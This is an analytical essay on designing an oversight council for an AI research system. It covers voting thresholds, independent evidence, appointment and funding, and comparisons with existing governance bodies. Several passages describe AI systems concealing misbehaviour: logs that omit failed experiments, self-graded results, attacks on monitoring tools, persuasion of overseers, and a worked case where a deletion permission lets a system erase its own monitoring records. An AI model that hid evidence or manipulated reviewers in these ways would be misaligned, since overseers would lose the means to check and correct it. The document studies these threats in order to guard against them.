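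| During the weeks of waiting | An unused approval expires after a few days | The old approvals no longer work |
| When the attackers acted | A 48-hour timelock | Other members can see the takeover coming and cancel it |

Only the plain statement would have corrected the members' mistake. The other rules rely on someone else noticing it or on the attackers running out of time. An expiry date might have made the attackers hurry. A timelock would have helped only if the attackers were not also taking over the power to cancel.

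If a deception fools each of five members independently with probability 0.3, attackers get at least two approvals 47% of the time and at least four only 3% of the time. A higher threshold helps much less when the members' errors have a common cause, such as one misleading description shown to all five.

### Evidence that comes from the system

An expert could have examined Drift's transactions before anyone approved them. A council that oversees an AI system may have more trouble getting independent facts, because the system may have produced much of the evidence. When the research system asks for longer experiments, the council's file might contain logs that the system wrote, its summary of those logs and its argument for the request. If the logs omit a failed experiment, the summary and the argument probably will too, and nine people won't discover it by reading the file carefully.

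Such a gap may be deliberate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to protect the tools that record a system's behaviour as strictly as other critical security equipment. Separate monitoring software helps, but it also has flaws. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

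In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, an October 2026 preprint, Li, Liu and colleagues ask what a judgment needs from outside the system's own record. They call this *reference information*, meaning trusted information to compare the system's behaviour with, such as reliable labels or an authorised specification.

Their argument starts with two runs of a system that leave identical records, although the system kept to its goal in one run and drifted from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not solve this. Similarly, a bibliography entry for an invented paper can look exactly like an entry for a real one, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. Li and colleagues mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained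 a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

The proof rules out a monitor that is right on every run. A monitor could still be right most of the time if such pairs are rare, but the proof gives no estimate of how rare they are. Given this result, it would be useful for the council's secretary to ask, for each factual claim in a request, whether the record could look the same if the claim were false.

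| Claim in the request | How the record could mislead | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments stayed on company machines | The log omits outside connections | Traffic records from the network provider |
| No experiment ran for more than 24 hours | The system recorded the finishing times itself | The clock of a separate scheduler |
| The results were correct | The system graded its own work | A sample of experiments repeated on another machine |

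Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart the outside checks can be. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier units were correct, then a stretch of *L* units is entirely correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. This lower bound stays at or above a target τ as long as *L* is no more than ln τ ÷ ln *p*, rounded down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the checks can be up to 13 units apart.

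A council would probably want better odds than 50%. Raising the target to 90% cuts the stretch between checks to two units, or to ten if *p* is 0.99. The value of *p* must come from validated tests, since a system that overestimated its own *p* would be checked less often. Whatever the spacing, Li and colleagues want a check before every irreversible action. They accept that software can do much of the checking, but they leave authorising and changing the system's goal to people or institutions.

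### A persuasive case for more freedom

Even when every fact in the file is right, the AI system may argue for its request more persuasively than anyone argues against it. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

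These results compare persuaders with each other. They don't measure how well a trained committee resists persuasion when it has five days to think, can check an argument against outside evidence and can hear a colleague object. A persuasive argument also isn't necessarily false, since a system may argue well for a harmless request. But time protects the council only if members use it to consider more than the system's case. If the file contains nothing else, they will spend the five days reading only one side of the argument.

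A high voting threshold is also sensitive to small changes in opinion. If each of the nine members independently votes yes with probability 0.5, a loosening decision gets the seven votes it needs 9% of the time. If a skilful argument raises that probability to 0.7, the decision passes 46% of the time.

The council could have the manager who sponsors a request write the case for it in his own words and answer for it at the meeting. The AI system would answer questions only in writing, through the secretary, and every member would see the same answers. That way, the system could not privately find out what worries each member and tailor its argument to her.

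### More requests than members can read

Members can also approve something they don't understand because they haven't had time to read it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, expects that as AI agents spread, users will face thousands of authorisation requests and start to approve them by reflex. The paper argues this from current practice and does not measure it. Anthropic and Perplexity described a similar problem to the US government, with users who stop reading confirmation prompts.

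A council reviews fewer requests than a user clicking through prompts, but each one takes longer to study. Suppose a nine-member council receives twelve requests before a meeting, and each member has time to study three. Members choose their three at random and vote yes on the rest. One request is dangerous, and anyone who studies it will vote no. If blocking a request takes three no votes, there is a 60% chance that too few members will have studied the dangerous one and it will pass.

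If the secretary assigns the reading instead, the nine members can do 27 readings in total, enough for three members to read each of nine requests. One reader who misses the problem is then enough to let a dangerous request through. A cap of three requests per meeting would let every member study all of them.

Under a cap, managers will want to combine many small requests into one broad one. South describes the same conflict for agents, where granting permission in advance saves people from constant prompts but is at odds with giving an agent only the access it needs. The charter could require each request to cover one permission. It could also let the council decide the order in which it hears requests, since otherwise a manager could fill the agenda with trivial ones and add the important one last. The cap should apply only to loosening decisions, so that a full agenda never delays a restriction.

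### Evaluators with access to the company

Members with other jobs won't have time to collect the reference information, so the council could employ two or three staff of its own, with permission to read the system's and the company's records. They should report to the council, which should also set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. If the project's manager could dismiss them, they might be slow to report bad news.

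Outside evaluators can help inform members. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to examine the unpublished information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

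CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

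These terms followed a dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this was not accurate for all of its discussions. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which experts regard as a threat to independence. WSOC-TV reports that the legislation Amodei outlined in November would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. A council could avoid this threat to independence by choosing the evaluator itself and having the company pay.

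In an earlier project, deep access let METR study benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing figures and staff surveys, and interview about 15 people. Its researchers spent 11 weeks trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this work began well before the embedded scheme and is separate from it.

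Researchers estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two numbers measure different things, and the second comes from informal polls and interviews, but a council that heard only from enthusiastic staff would form a very different view from one that also saw the benchmark scores.

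METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had little confidence in this finding. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's explanation that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with less access or time might have stopped at one of the earlier views and reported it in good faith.

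Readers outside the company cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up their work. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would have shown others how to achieve it and made the risks worse.

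*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the study came out, objects to relying on judgments whose basis nobody else can see. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Because evaluators lack the established rules that auditors apply to accounts, other experts need to see the evidence so that they can argue about the method too.

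A council is better placed than the public because its members can promise confidentiality and read the full report. The charter should explicitly give them the right to read it. Otherwise the company could give them only the redacted version, and they would know the evaluator's conclusion without being able to question it. Members could also ask for corrections before a vote. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version to reflect the changes its updated review anticipated.

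### A request to delete old files

Suppose the research system's storage is nearly full, and its manager asks the council to let the system delete old files. He calls this "routine storage maintenance". The case file contains the system's log of 200 trial deletions, all marked as safe, and an estimate that the permission would save six hours of work a week.

The council's staff first write a plain one-page statement of what the system can do now, what it will be able to do after the vote and what nobody can undo. They discover that the old files include records of the system's own experiments, so they add that the system will be able to erase evidence about its own behaviour. The manager had not hidden this, because he thought of the records as just old files.

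Staff then compare the log with a backup that the system cannot alter, and find that three of the 200 deleted files were monitoring records. A random check of 50 deletions would have had a 58% chance of finding at least one of the three, and a check of 100 would have had an 88% chance. Checking all 200 is worthwhile for a permission like this one.

Members get five days' notice, but this doesn't ensure that they read the file. A 60-page file with 400 words a page takes two hours to read at 200 words a minute, so the charter could require members to set aside at least that long. Software can record how long a document stays open, but not whether anyone is looking at it. A better test is to have each member write one sentence before the meeting on what the system will be able to do that it cannot do now. If, for example, two members write only that it will free up disk space, the chair sends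 them back to the plain statement and doesn't take the vote until they have understood it.

Members also send the secretary a provisional vote and their main reason before they discuss the request. If the council's engineer spoke first and called the request harmless, less technical members might follow her and never mention their doubts. The private votes are six in favour and three against. Members can change their votes later, but their doubts are already recorded, and the chair can ask anyone who changes sides what new fact or argument persuaded them. Private votes don't prevent common-cause errors, so staff have to do the outside checks first.

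One member must oppose the request, whatever she thinks of it. This job rotates and comes with some staff time. Colleagues may discount her objections because they know she has to make them, so the charter requires her to bring either evidence from outside the file or a safer alternative. She must not use the research system, or a copy of it, to prepare her case. She asks why a system short of temporary storage needs access to permanent records, and proposes letting it delete only temporary files more than 90 days old.

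If the charter lets the council narrow a permission without fresh notice, members can vote on the narrower version at once. It passes 8–1, and the timelock begins. Before the timelock ends, staff try to delete a dummy monitoring record using the new permission, and the software blocks the deletion. If the original request had passed, the system could have deleted the records the council would need to judge its next request.

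## Existing and proposed bodies: who appoints them and what they can stop

A council member who sees the danger in a request may still vote for it if the manager behind it can dismiss her. Members' freedom to disagree with the company depends on who appoints them, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes two public failures by companies to set up such a board. In one, Google appointed eight people to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, two of whom were controversial. Employees petitioned to remove the two, another member resigned in protest, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

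Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an 11-member ethics board on AI and policing for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the drones but also ended the board. Axon later set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

### Who fills the seats

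Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise choose a board's first members, because a bad first choice can destroy the board. They think a board is more independent if it then chooses later members itself. A company that keeps appointing members can change a board's direction without overruling it.

The voting rules of the council of nine determine how many seats are too many for one appointer to fill, assuming appointees always vote as their appointer wishes.

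| Seats one appointer controls | What those members can do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Block every loosening decision, or order a 14-day stop |
| 4 | Also prevent a quorum for ordinary business by staying away |
| 5 | Also win ordinary votes, and make any stop lapse by refusing to confirm it |
| 7 | Also loosen the system's limits, and leave too few other members to order a stop |

Four members could block an ordinary vote to tighten the system's limits by staying away, so the company should appoint no more than three. The chief executive might appoint three members, a scientific academy three, and the sitting members the other three. Any two of these appointers would together fill six seats, so the academy should not depend on the company for money. Sitting members may also choose colleagues who think as they do, which makes the members more likely to make the same mistakes.

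The length of terms determines how quickly an appointer can fill a body with her own choices. Suppose a new chief executive gains the right to fill every vacancy on a nine-member body. If members serve three years and three terms end each year, her appointees hold three seats after the first round of appointments, six after the second and all nine after the third. If members served one year, her appointees would hold all nine after the first round.

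### Dismissal, pay and conflicts of interest

Long terms give no protection if the appointer can dismiss members at will. Schuett and colleagues would allow dismissal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a member's decisions.

If five of the council's nine members could dismiss a colleague, they could remove the three who had ordered a stop. Requiring seven votes would let those three block one another's dismissal. It would also protect three members who had all taken bribes, so the charter should also let someone outside the council dismiss a member for proven corruption.

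Pay affects both how much work members do and how much they have to lose. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which came to $15,000 plus travel for two official meetings a year. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, reportedly receive six-figure salaries for part-time work. A member of the council who has to read long files needs pay closer to the Oversight Board's, but a large salary also gives her a reason to please the company.

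Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that a company must not be able to take back an overseer's funding because it dislikes a decision. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have firsthand knowledge of the problem and an interest in defending the model. They recommend irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms, with dismissal only for cause. The research company could follow this advice by paying three years of the council's budget into a separate trust before the first members take office.

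Some conflicts of interest should exclude a person from membership, such as owning the company's shares, working for it or a competitor, or being closely related to one of its managers. A member with an occasional conflict, as when her former student leads a project, need only abstain from that vote. But three abstentions are enough to block a loosening decision, so a candidate who would often have to abstain is a poor choice.

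### Meta's Oversight Board

When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only existing ethics board whose decisions bound a company. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta therefore does not employ the members, but it does appoint the trustees.

A formation committee chose the board's first members. A committee of the board selects later ones and recommends renewals and removals. The public can also suggest candidates. Terms last three years and can be renewed twice. Panels of members decide cases, and decisions need a majority of those present. Members cannot vote by proxy or abstain when deliberating on a case. They must get at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, though the two-day minimum doesn't apply in an imminent emergency.

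By July 2026, according to Yoshino and Lemos, the board had issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to restore or remove posts. It had also made over 300 non-binding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of these in whole or in part. That figure counts a small change of wording the same as a burdensome new policy, and partial adoption the same as full adoption, so it is a poor measure of how much Meta conceded.

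The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta only on individual posts. An equivalent body for an AI company could order a chatbot to answer a question it had wrongly refused, but could not take the model offline. Yoshino and Lemos accept that moderating posts differs from governing AI, but think the rules for restraining a powerful company still apply. That is plausible for appointment and funding. But Meta loses little by restoring a post, so the Board's record does not show whether a company would obey an order to give up a major product.

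### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors but does not give it power over products.

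The trust is meant to have five trustees. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn 2026) reports the last appointment before the filing. Yoshino and Lemos object that trustees serve only one-year terms, that the agreement governing the trust is secret, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. Because the trustees elect each other, a dissenter depends mainly on her fellow trustees to keep her seat, but the company has some influence over who replaces her because it has a right to be consulted.

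The trust's majority was fragile before the share sale. The business ethicist Kingston points to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust formed a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant by 7 October. The vacancy left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and gave the deciding vote in a tie to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the board is supposed to supervise.

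The arrangement for the public company has a different weak point, the seventh seat on the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news summary compiled partly by AI, the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director also requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

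If the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can replace their three directors with people who will vote to stop the release. If the three directors elected by shareholders vote the other way, the seventh director decides, and the trustees cannot replace that director on their own. The trustees cannot block the release themselves, because they have no role in the company's daily operations. They also cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

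The nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the stock exchange allows this because the trust elects most of the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" that does not need an independent nominating committee. The trust's power over the board therefore lets a founder help choose the director who could decide against the trust.

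Anthropic's seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share. A majority of the seven directs those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four founders who agree can usually decide the outcome. Each public share carries a vote, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree. The complaint in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have "zero voice" is therefore slightly too strong. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

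These arrangements would help Anthropic's leaders pause a profitable model over investors' objections, but they would be much less useful to trustees trying to stop leaders who wanted to go ahead. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

The balance would shift if most founders left. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the founders' share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and that the transition takes another 450 days. After that, the trust would keep its right to appoint directors. Mowshowitz doubts that this would make the trust an effective check on dangerous models, because he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

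### Committees of a company's own board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI announced this power in September 2024. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has used it, because a delay it ordered would look like any other postponement. The power exists for decisions like OpenAI's release of Astra, which came after outside testers said they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

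Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for a board committee and an external auditor at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor can report that a safety control has failed, but the company's directors decide whether to act on the report.

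The table compares these bodies with the council, using the appointment rules suggested above. A dash marks an unconfirmed rule.

| Body | Members | Appointment | Term and dismissal | Quorum and vote | Delay or emergency power | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of nine | 9 | Three appointers with three seats each | Three years; dismissal takes seven votes and a listed reason | Quorum of six; majority of those present, or seven of nine seats to loosen | 48-hour timelock; any three members can order a 14-day stop | Software that checks members' signatures |
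| OpenAI's committee | Company directors | OpenAI's board | – | – | Can delay a release | Authority over managers |
| Anthropic's trust | Five trustees intended | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | One-year terms; trust agreement unpublished on 7 October 2026 | Trust agreement unpublished on 7 October 2026 | No direct power over models | Elects and removes directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 in 2023 | A formation committee at first, then the board itself | Three years, renewable twice; a committee recommends removals | Quorum –; majority of those present | Can hold special meetings in an emergency | Contract, for decisions on posts |
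| Board committees under the accord | Company directors | Each company's board | – | – | – | None in law |

### Proposals for bodies above the companies

Each body in the table depends on a single company, so none could stop a rival's model. Several proposals would create an industry-wide body, and they differ mainly in who would control it and whether companies could ignore it.

The most modest proposed body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) relays a report that it would be independent of government, set benchmarks for the three companies' existing public safety commitments, and help developers test models before release. The companies were still considering whether it should assess models itself. Such a body could find that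 a company had broken a promise, but a company could avoid that finding by promising little.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would go further. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, funded by US financial firms, that regulates them under government supervision. TechCentral reports that AI companies would pay for the body and independent technical experts would form a majority of its board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily for a review of up to 30 days. Once the review's tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to enter the US market.

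Making the tests compulsory matters more than who sits on the board. A company that expects to fail a voluntary test can decline to take it. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, points out that comparable international bodies for banking and financial crime worked because breaking their standards carried real penalties. If tests were compulsory and the law fixed the fees, a company could also no longer threaten to withdraw its funding over a bad result.

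Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. The agency could stop releases from its first day, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could dismiss its heads at will. An agency like this could therefore restrain companies but would struggle to resist a president who wants a model released or wants to punish a company he dislikes.

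Creating Hassabis's body or Amodei's agency would not automatically remove the export-control power that the government used against Fable. A US standards body would struggle to compel Chinese developers to submit their models, and could not recall any weights they had already published.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council above national governments, initially made up of the United States and China, to govern a ban on training the largest models. Training that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total would be illegal, and training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Member states would track AI chips to check compliance and could impose sanctions or, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project.

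With only two members, any voting rule that requires more than half the votes gives each a veto. Either member could also block tighter limits, as under the unanimity rule proposed for AI chips. The council will need tighter limits as better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Adding a third member would remove the veto under a simple majority, but the United States and China would have little reason to join a council that could outvote them.

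Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Leaving responsibility with each company

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta believes that no single private or public body should govern AI and that each company should be responsible for its own products' safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia similarly calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve.

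This position is worth taking seriously because a company's engineers know its system better than a committee that meets a few times a year, and a company that bears sole responsibility for a failure cannot blame the regulator that approved the model. A shared standards body also creates its own common-cause error, because if its test fails to detect a danger, every company that relies on the test will miss it too.

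A company does not bear all the harm it causes, which weakens the argument. If a release earns a company $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage to other people, the expected damage is $5 billion, five times the gain. But a company worth $50 billion could lose at most that amount, an expected loss of $500 million, so it would still profit on average. Meta has also accepted the case for outside judgement, on a smaller scale, by giving its Oversight Board the final decision on individual posts.

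Critics on the other side think the proposed bodies would leave the companies with too much control. In the Los Angeles Times, the columnist Michael Hiltzik calls the regulation that the big AI companies favour "tantamount to self-regulation". Wheeler warns that a process that includes only the companies solves their problems and lets governments appear to act.

Standards written with the leading companies could also keep out competitors, since an established company can afford months of tests and may already have designed its models around them. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which partly answers this objection, but a start-up would lose the exemption once its models were good enough to compete. He expects companies to want the "frontier" label, which he calls "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", so the body that awards it would also award a commercial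 advantage.

Countries that use frontier models but don't develop them have a different complaint. TechCentral notes that no African government would have a voice in Hassabis's body, although its decisions would determine which models reach African customers. For this reason, Yoshino and Lemos would require members from many regions. That would make a body more representative, but it wouldn't give those members power over decisions the US government makes outside it.

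### Stopping a system its owner wants to run

Of these bodies, only the government has publicly stopped a frontier model against its owner's wishes, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable. Amodei's agency could do the same under clearer rules, and Hassabis's body could keep a model off the US market once the body's tests became compulsory. The Executive Council could stop a project in any country that the member states were able to inspect or coerce.

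OpenAI's committee can overrule managers who want to release a model, but its members are directors of the company they oversee. Anthropic's trust can appoint directors but depends on them to act. Meta's Oversight Board can issue binding orders, but only about posts. The planned Standards Authority could only advise or embarrass its founders, and the accord's auditors could do little more.

A company's council can come closer to having real power to stop the company if it is a separate legal entity and has a contract with the company. Schuett and colleagues stress that even then the council cannot force the company to obey, because the worst legal consequence is having to pay for breaching the contract. They expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment.

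The payment therefore has to be large. Suppose a forbidden experiment is worth $10 million to the research company, and there is a 50% chance that the council discovers it and wins its claim. A payment of $15 million would cost the company $7.5 million on average, so it would still gain by disobeying. The payment would have to exceed $20 million to make disobeying a loss on average. The right to collect it should belong to someone who doesn't depend on the company for money, such as a research partner whose data the experiment would put at risk.

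The contract also has to say when the company can override the council. Schuett and colleagues mention a clause that lets a company's directors overrule an ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. Overriding the council's refusal of a loosening decision could then require seven-ninths of the directors. But the council's emergency stop needs only three of nine votes, so a third of the directors could restart the system. The contract should exclude stops from any such override, or the company could cancel them more easily than the council can order them.

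## Published reasons, appeals and changes to the rules

A contract can penalize a company for ignoring its council, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to respect the council's decisions. *Legitimacy* here can mean either that a body has the right to decide a matter or that the people affected, including those who disagree, accept its decisions as binding.

A valid vote doesn't guarantee that a council has the right to make a decision, or that the people affected will accept it. Suppose the charter lets the council give the research system access to outside data, and eight members vote to let it analyse a partner hospital's patient records. If the hospital never agreed, the company had no right to give the council that power. If the hospital did agree, patients who first hear of the decision from a newspaper may still reject it. In the Venus case that Pahari and colleagues describe,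 most votes backed a takeover of the treasury, but winning gave those voters no right to money that belonged to all the members.

### What two Oversight Board members recommend

Yoshino and Lemos argue that effective oversight of AI companies needs independent overseers, standards that a company cannot change for day-to-day convenience, and published decisions. They want companies to respond publicly even when the overseers only give advice. They also object, citing a colleague, that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

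Yoshino and Lemos both belong to the Oversight Board, which is looking for work beyond Meta. In July 2026 the board published research on how ten AI models handle political speech. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board. On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Yoshino and Lemos are therefore recommending an institution much like their own, so it is fair to test their argument against the board's record.

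The Oversight Board's record is weakest on changes to Meta's rules. Yoshino and Lemos give Meta's community standards as an example of rules that could bind a company in advance. In January 2025 Meta relaxed those standards and announced the end of its fact-checking programme without consulting the board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a co-chair said the changes came as a surprise, and that a coalition of more than 250 groups and individuals asked the members to resign together. In April the board criticised Meta for acting "hastily", but it could not reverse the changes.

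The board also relies on international human rights law, which Meta cannot rewrite. This gives the board independent grounds for criticism but no power over Meta's general policies. A standard restrains a company only if the company cannot change it alone and someone can make binding rulings under it. The research company's contract could meet both conditions by requiring the council's consent to any change to the list of decisions that need seven votes.

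Funding is another weak point. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports the latest payment, from May 2026. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* adds that Meta had reportedly considered abandoning the board. Even if Meta cannot take back money already in the board's trust, it can decline to add more.

Publication has worked better. Outsiders can compare the board's decisions with Meta's replies and see where the two disagreed, and critics of the board rely heavily on these comparisons.

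### Reasons, dissents and the public record

Written reasons make it harder to approve a request as a favour, because members have to name evidence that others can check. Suppose the council votes 7–2 to let experiments run for 72 hours, and the majority writes that the scheduler has always ended experiments on time. The two dissenters write that nobody has tested it under heavy load. If the scheduler fails six months later, staff know which assumption was wrong and where to look first.

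Reasons take time to write, and a signed dissent can expose a member to pressure from the company. The charter could withhold dissenters' names from the published version until their terms end. The greater risk is that the reasons become a formula, such as "The council considered all relevant evidence", which would fit any decision. To prevent this, the charter could require the majority to state the strongest evidence against its decision and what would change its mind.

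Publishing the record stops the company from secretly loosening the system's limits or later changing its account of a decision. As with the report on an emergency stop, the council should be able to withhold details that would help an attacker, and it may also need to protect a partner's data. It should mark each omission, say who approved it and set a date to reconsider it. An outsider with access to the full text should check the omissions, since security can also be an excuse for hiding something embarrassing. A company can also defeat the purpose of publication by releasing thousands of pages of logs. The one-page plain statement that staff write for members would be more useful.

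### Notice to outsiders and appeals

The people a decision affects need their own notice, because notice to members does not reach them. If the council intends to open the hospital's records to the system, the hospital should hear about it before the vote, and patients should hear early enough to object. Otherwise the time for an appeal could run out before they know about the decision. Advance notice delays decisions and sometimes reveals what should stay secret, so after an emergency stop the notice has to follow the decision. Hardly anyone would read a sentence deep in a website's terms of service, even though it would formally count as notice.

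Appeals should go to people who did not make the original decision, because members who have published their reasons have a reputation to defend. The charter should also limit the grounds for appeal, for example to a breach of procedure, a conflict of interest, a factual error that could have changed the result, or new evidence. Without such limits, the appeal panel would vote again on the same question.

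An appeal that takes ten days is little help if the permission takes effect after 48 hours. One panel member should therefore be able to suspend a permission when an appeal raises a serious doubt. An appeal against a stop should leave the stop in force, because otherwise the company could restart the system by filing an appeal.

The panel must not become a way around the voting threshold either. If two of its three members could grant a permission that the council had refused, that permission would need only two votes instead of the usual seven. The panel should be able to cancel a permission itself, but it should only be able to return a refusal to the council for another vote.

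Oversight bodies can also receive more appeals than they can handle. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) argues that this is true of the Oversight Board, and notes criticism that the Board's choice of cases often seems to follow the headlines. A right of appeal means little to people whose cases are passed over because they got no press coverage. Choosing some cases at random would give everyone who appeals a chance of a hearing.

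### Outside review and the end of the council's powers

An appeal covers a single decision and happens only if somebody complains. A yearly outside review can also catch gradual change, such as twelve small permissions that together give the system far more freedom than anyone intended. Reviewers need funding and access to confidential files. They also need to choose the files themselves, because a sample picked by the council could easily include no flawed decisions. If three of the council's 60 decisions in a year were seriously flawed, a random sample of ten would have a 43% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 20 would have a 71% chance.

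A review becomes a formality when the council hires the same friendly reviewer each year, or when nobody has to act on the findings. The charter could require a new reviewer every three years and a published reply to each recommendation within 60 days.

A sunset clause on the council's powers prevents it from continuing out of habit after it has stopped doing its job. For example, the council's authority could end after four years unless the company and the research partners renew it. But a company that dislikes oversight could then end it by letting the term run out. So when the term ends, the council should lose the power to grant permissions, but its members should keep the power to stop the system until a successor body takes over. Renewal can also become routine, so the vote should come only after the outside reviewers have published their report.

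### Five votes that defeat a rule of seven

The council's charter requires seven votes for loosening decisions but has no rule yet for changing that number. If amendments counted as ordinary business, five members could lower the threshold to five and approve any permission they liked the next day. At a meeting of six members, four votes would be enough to lower the threshold.

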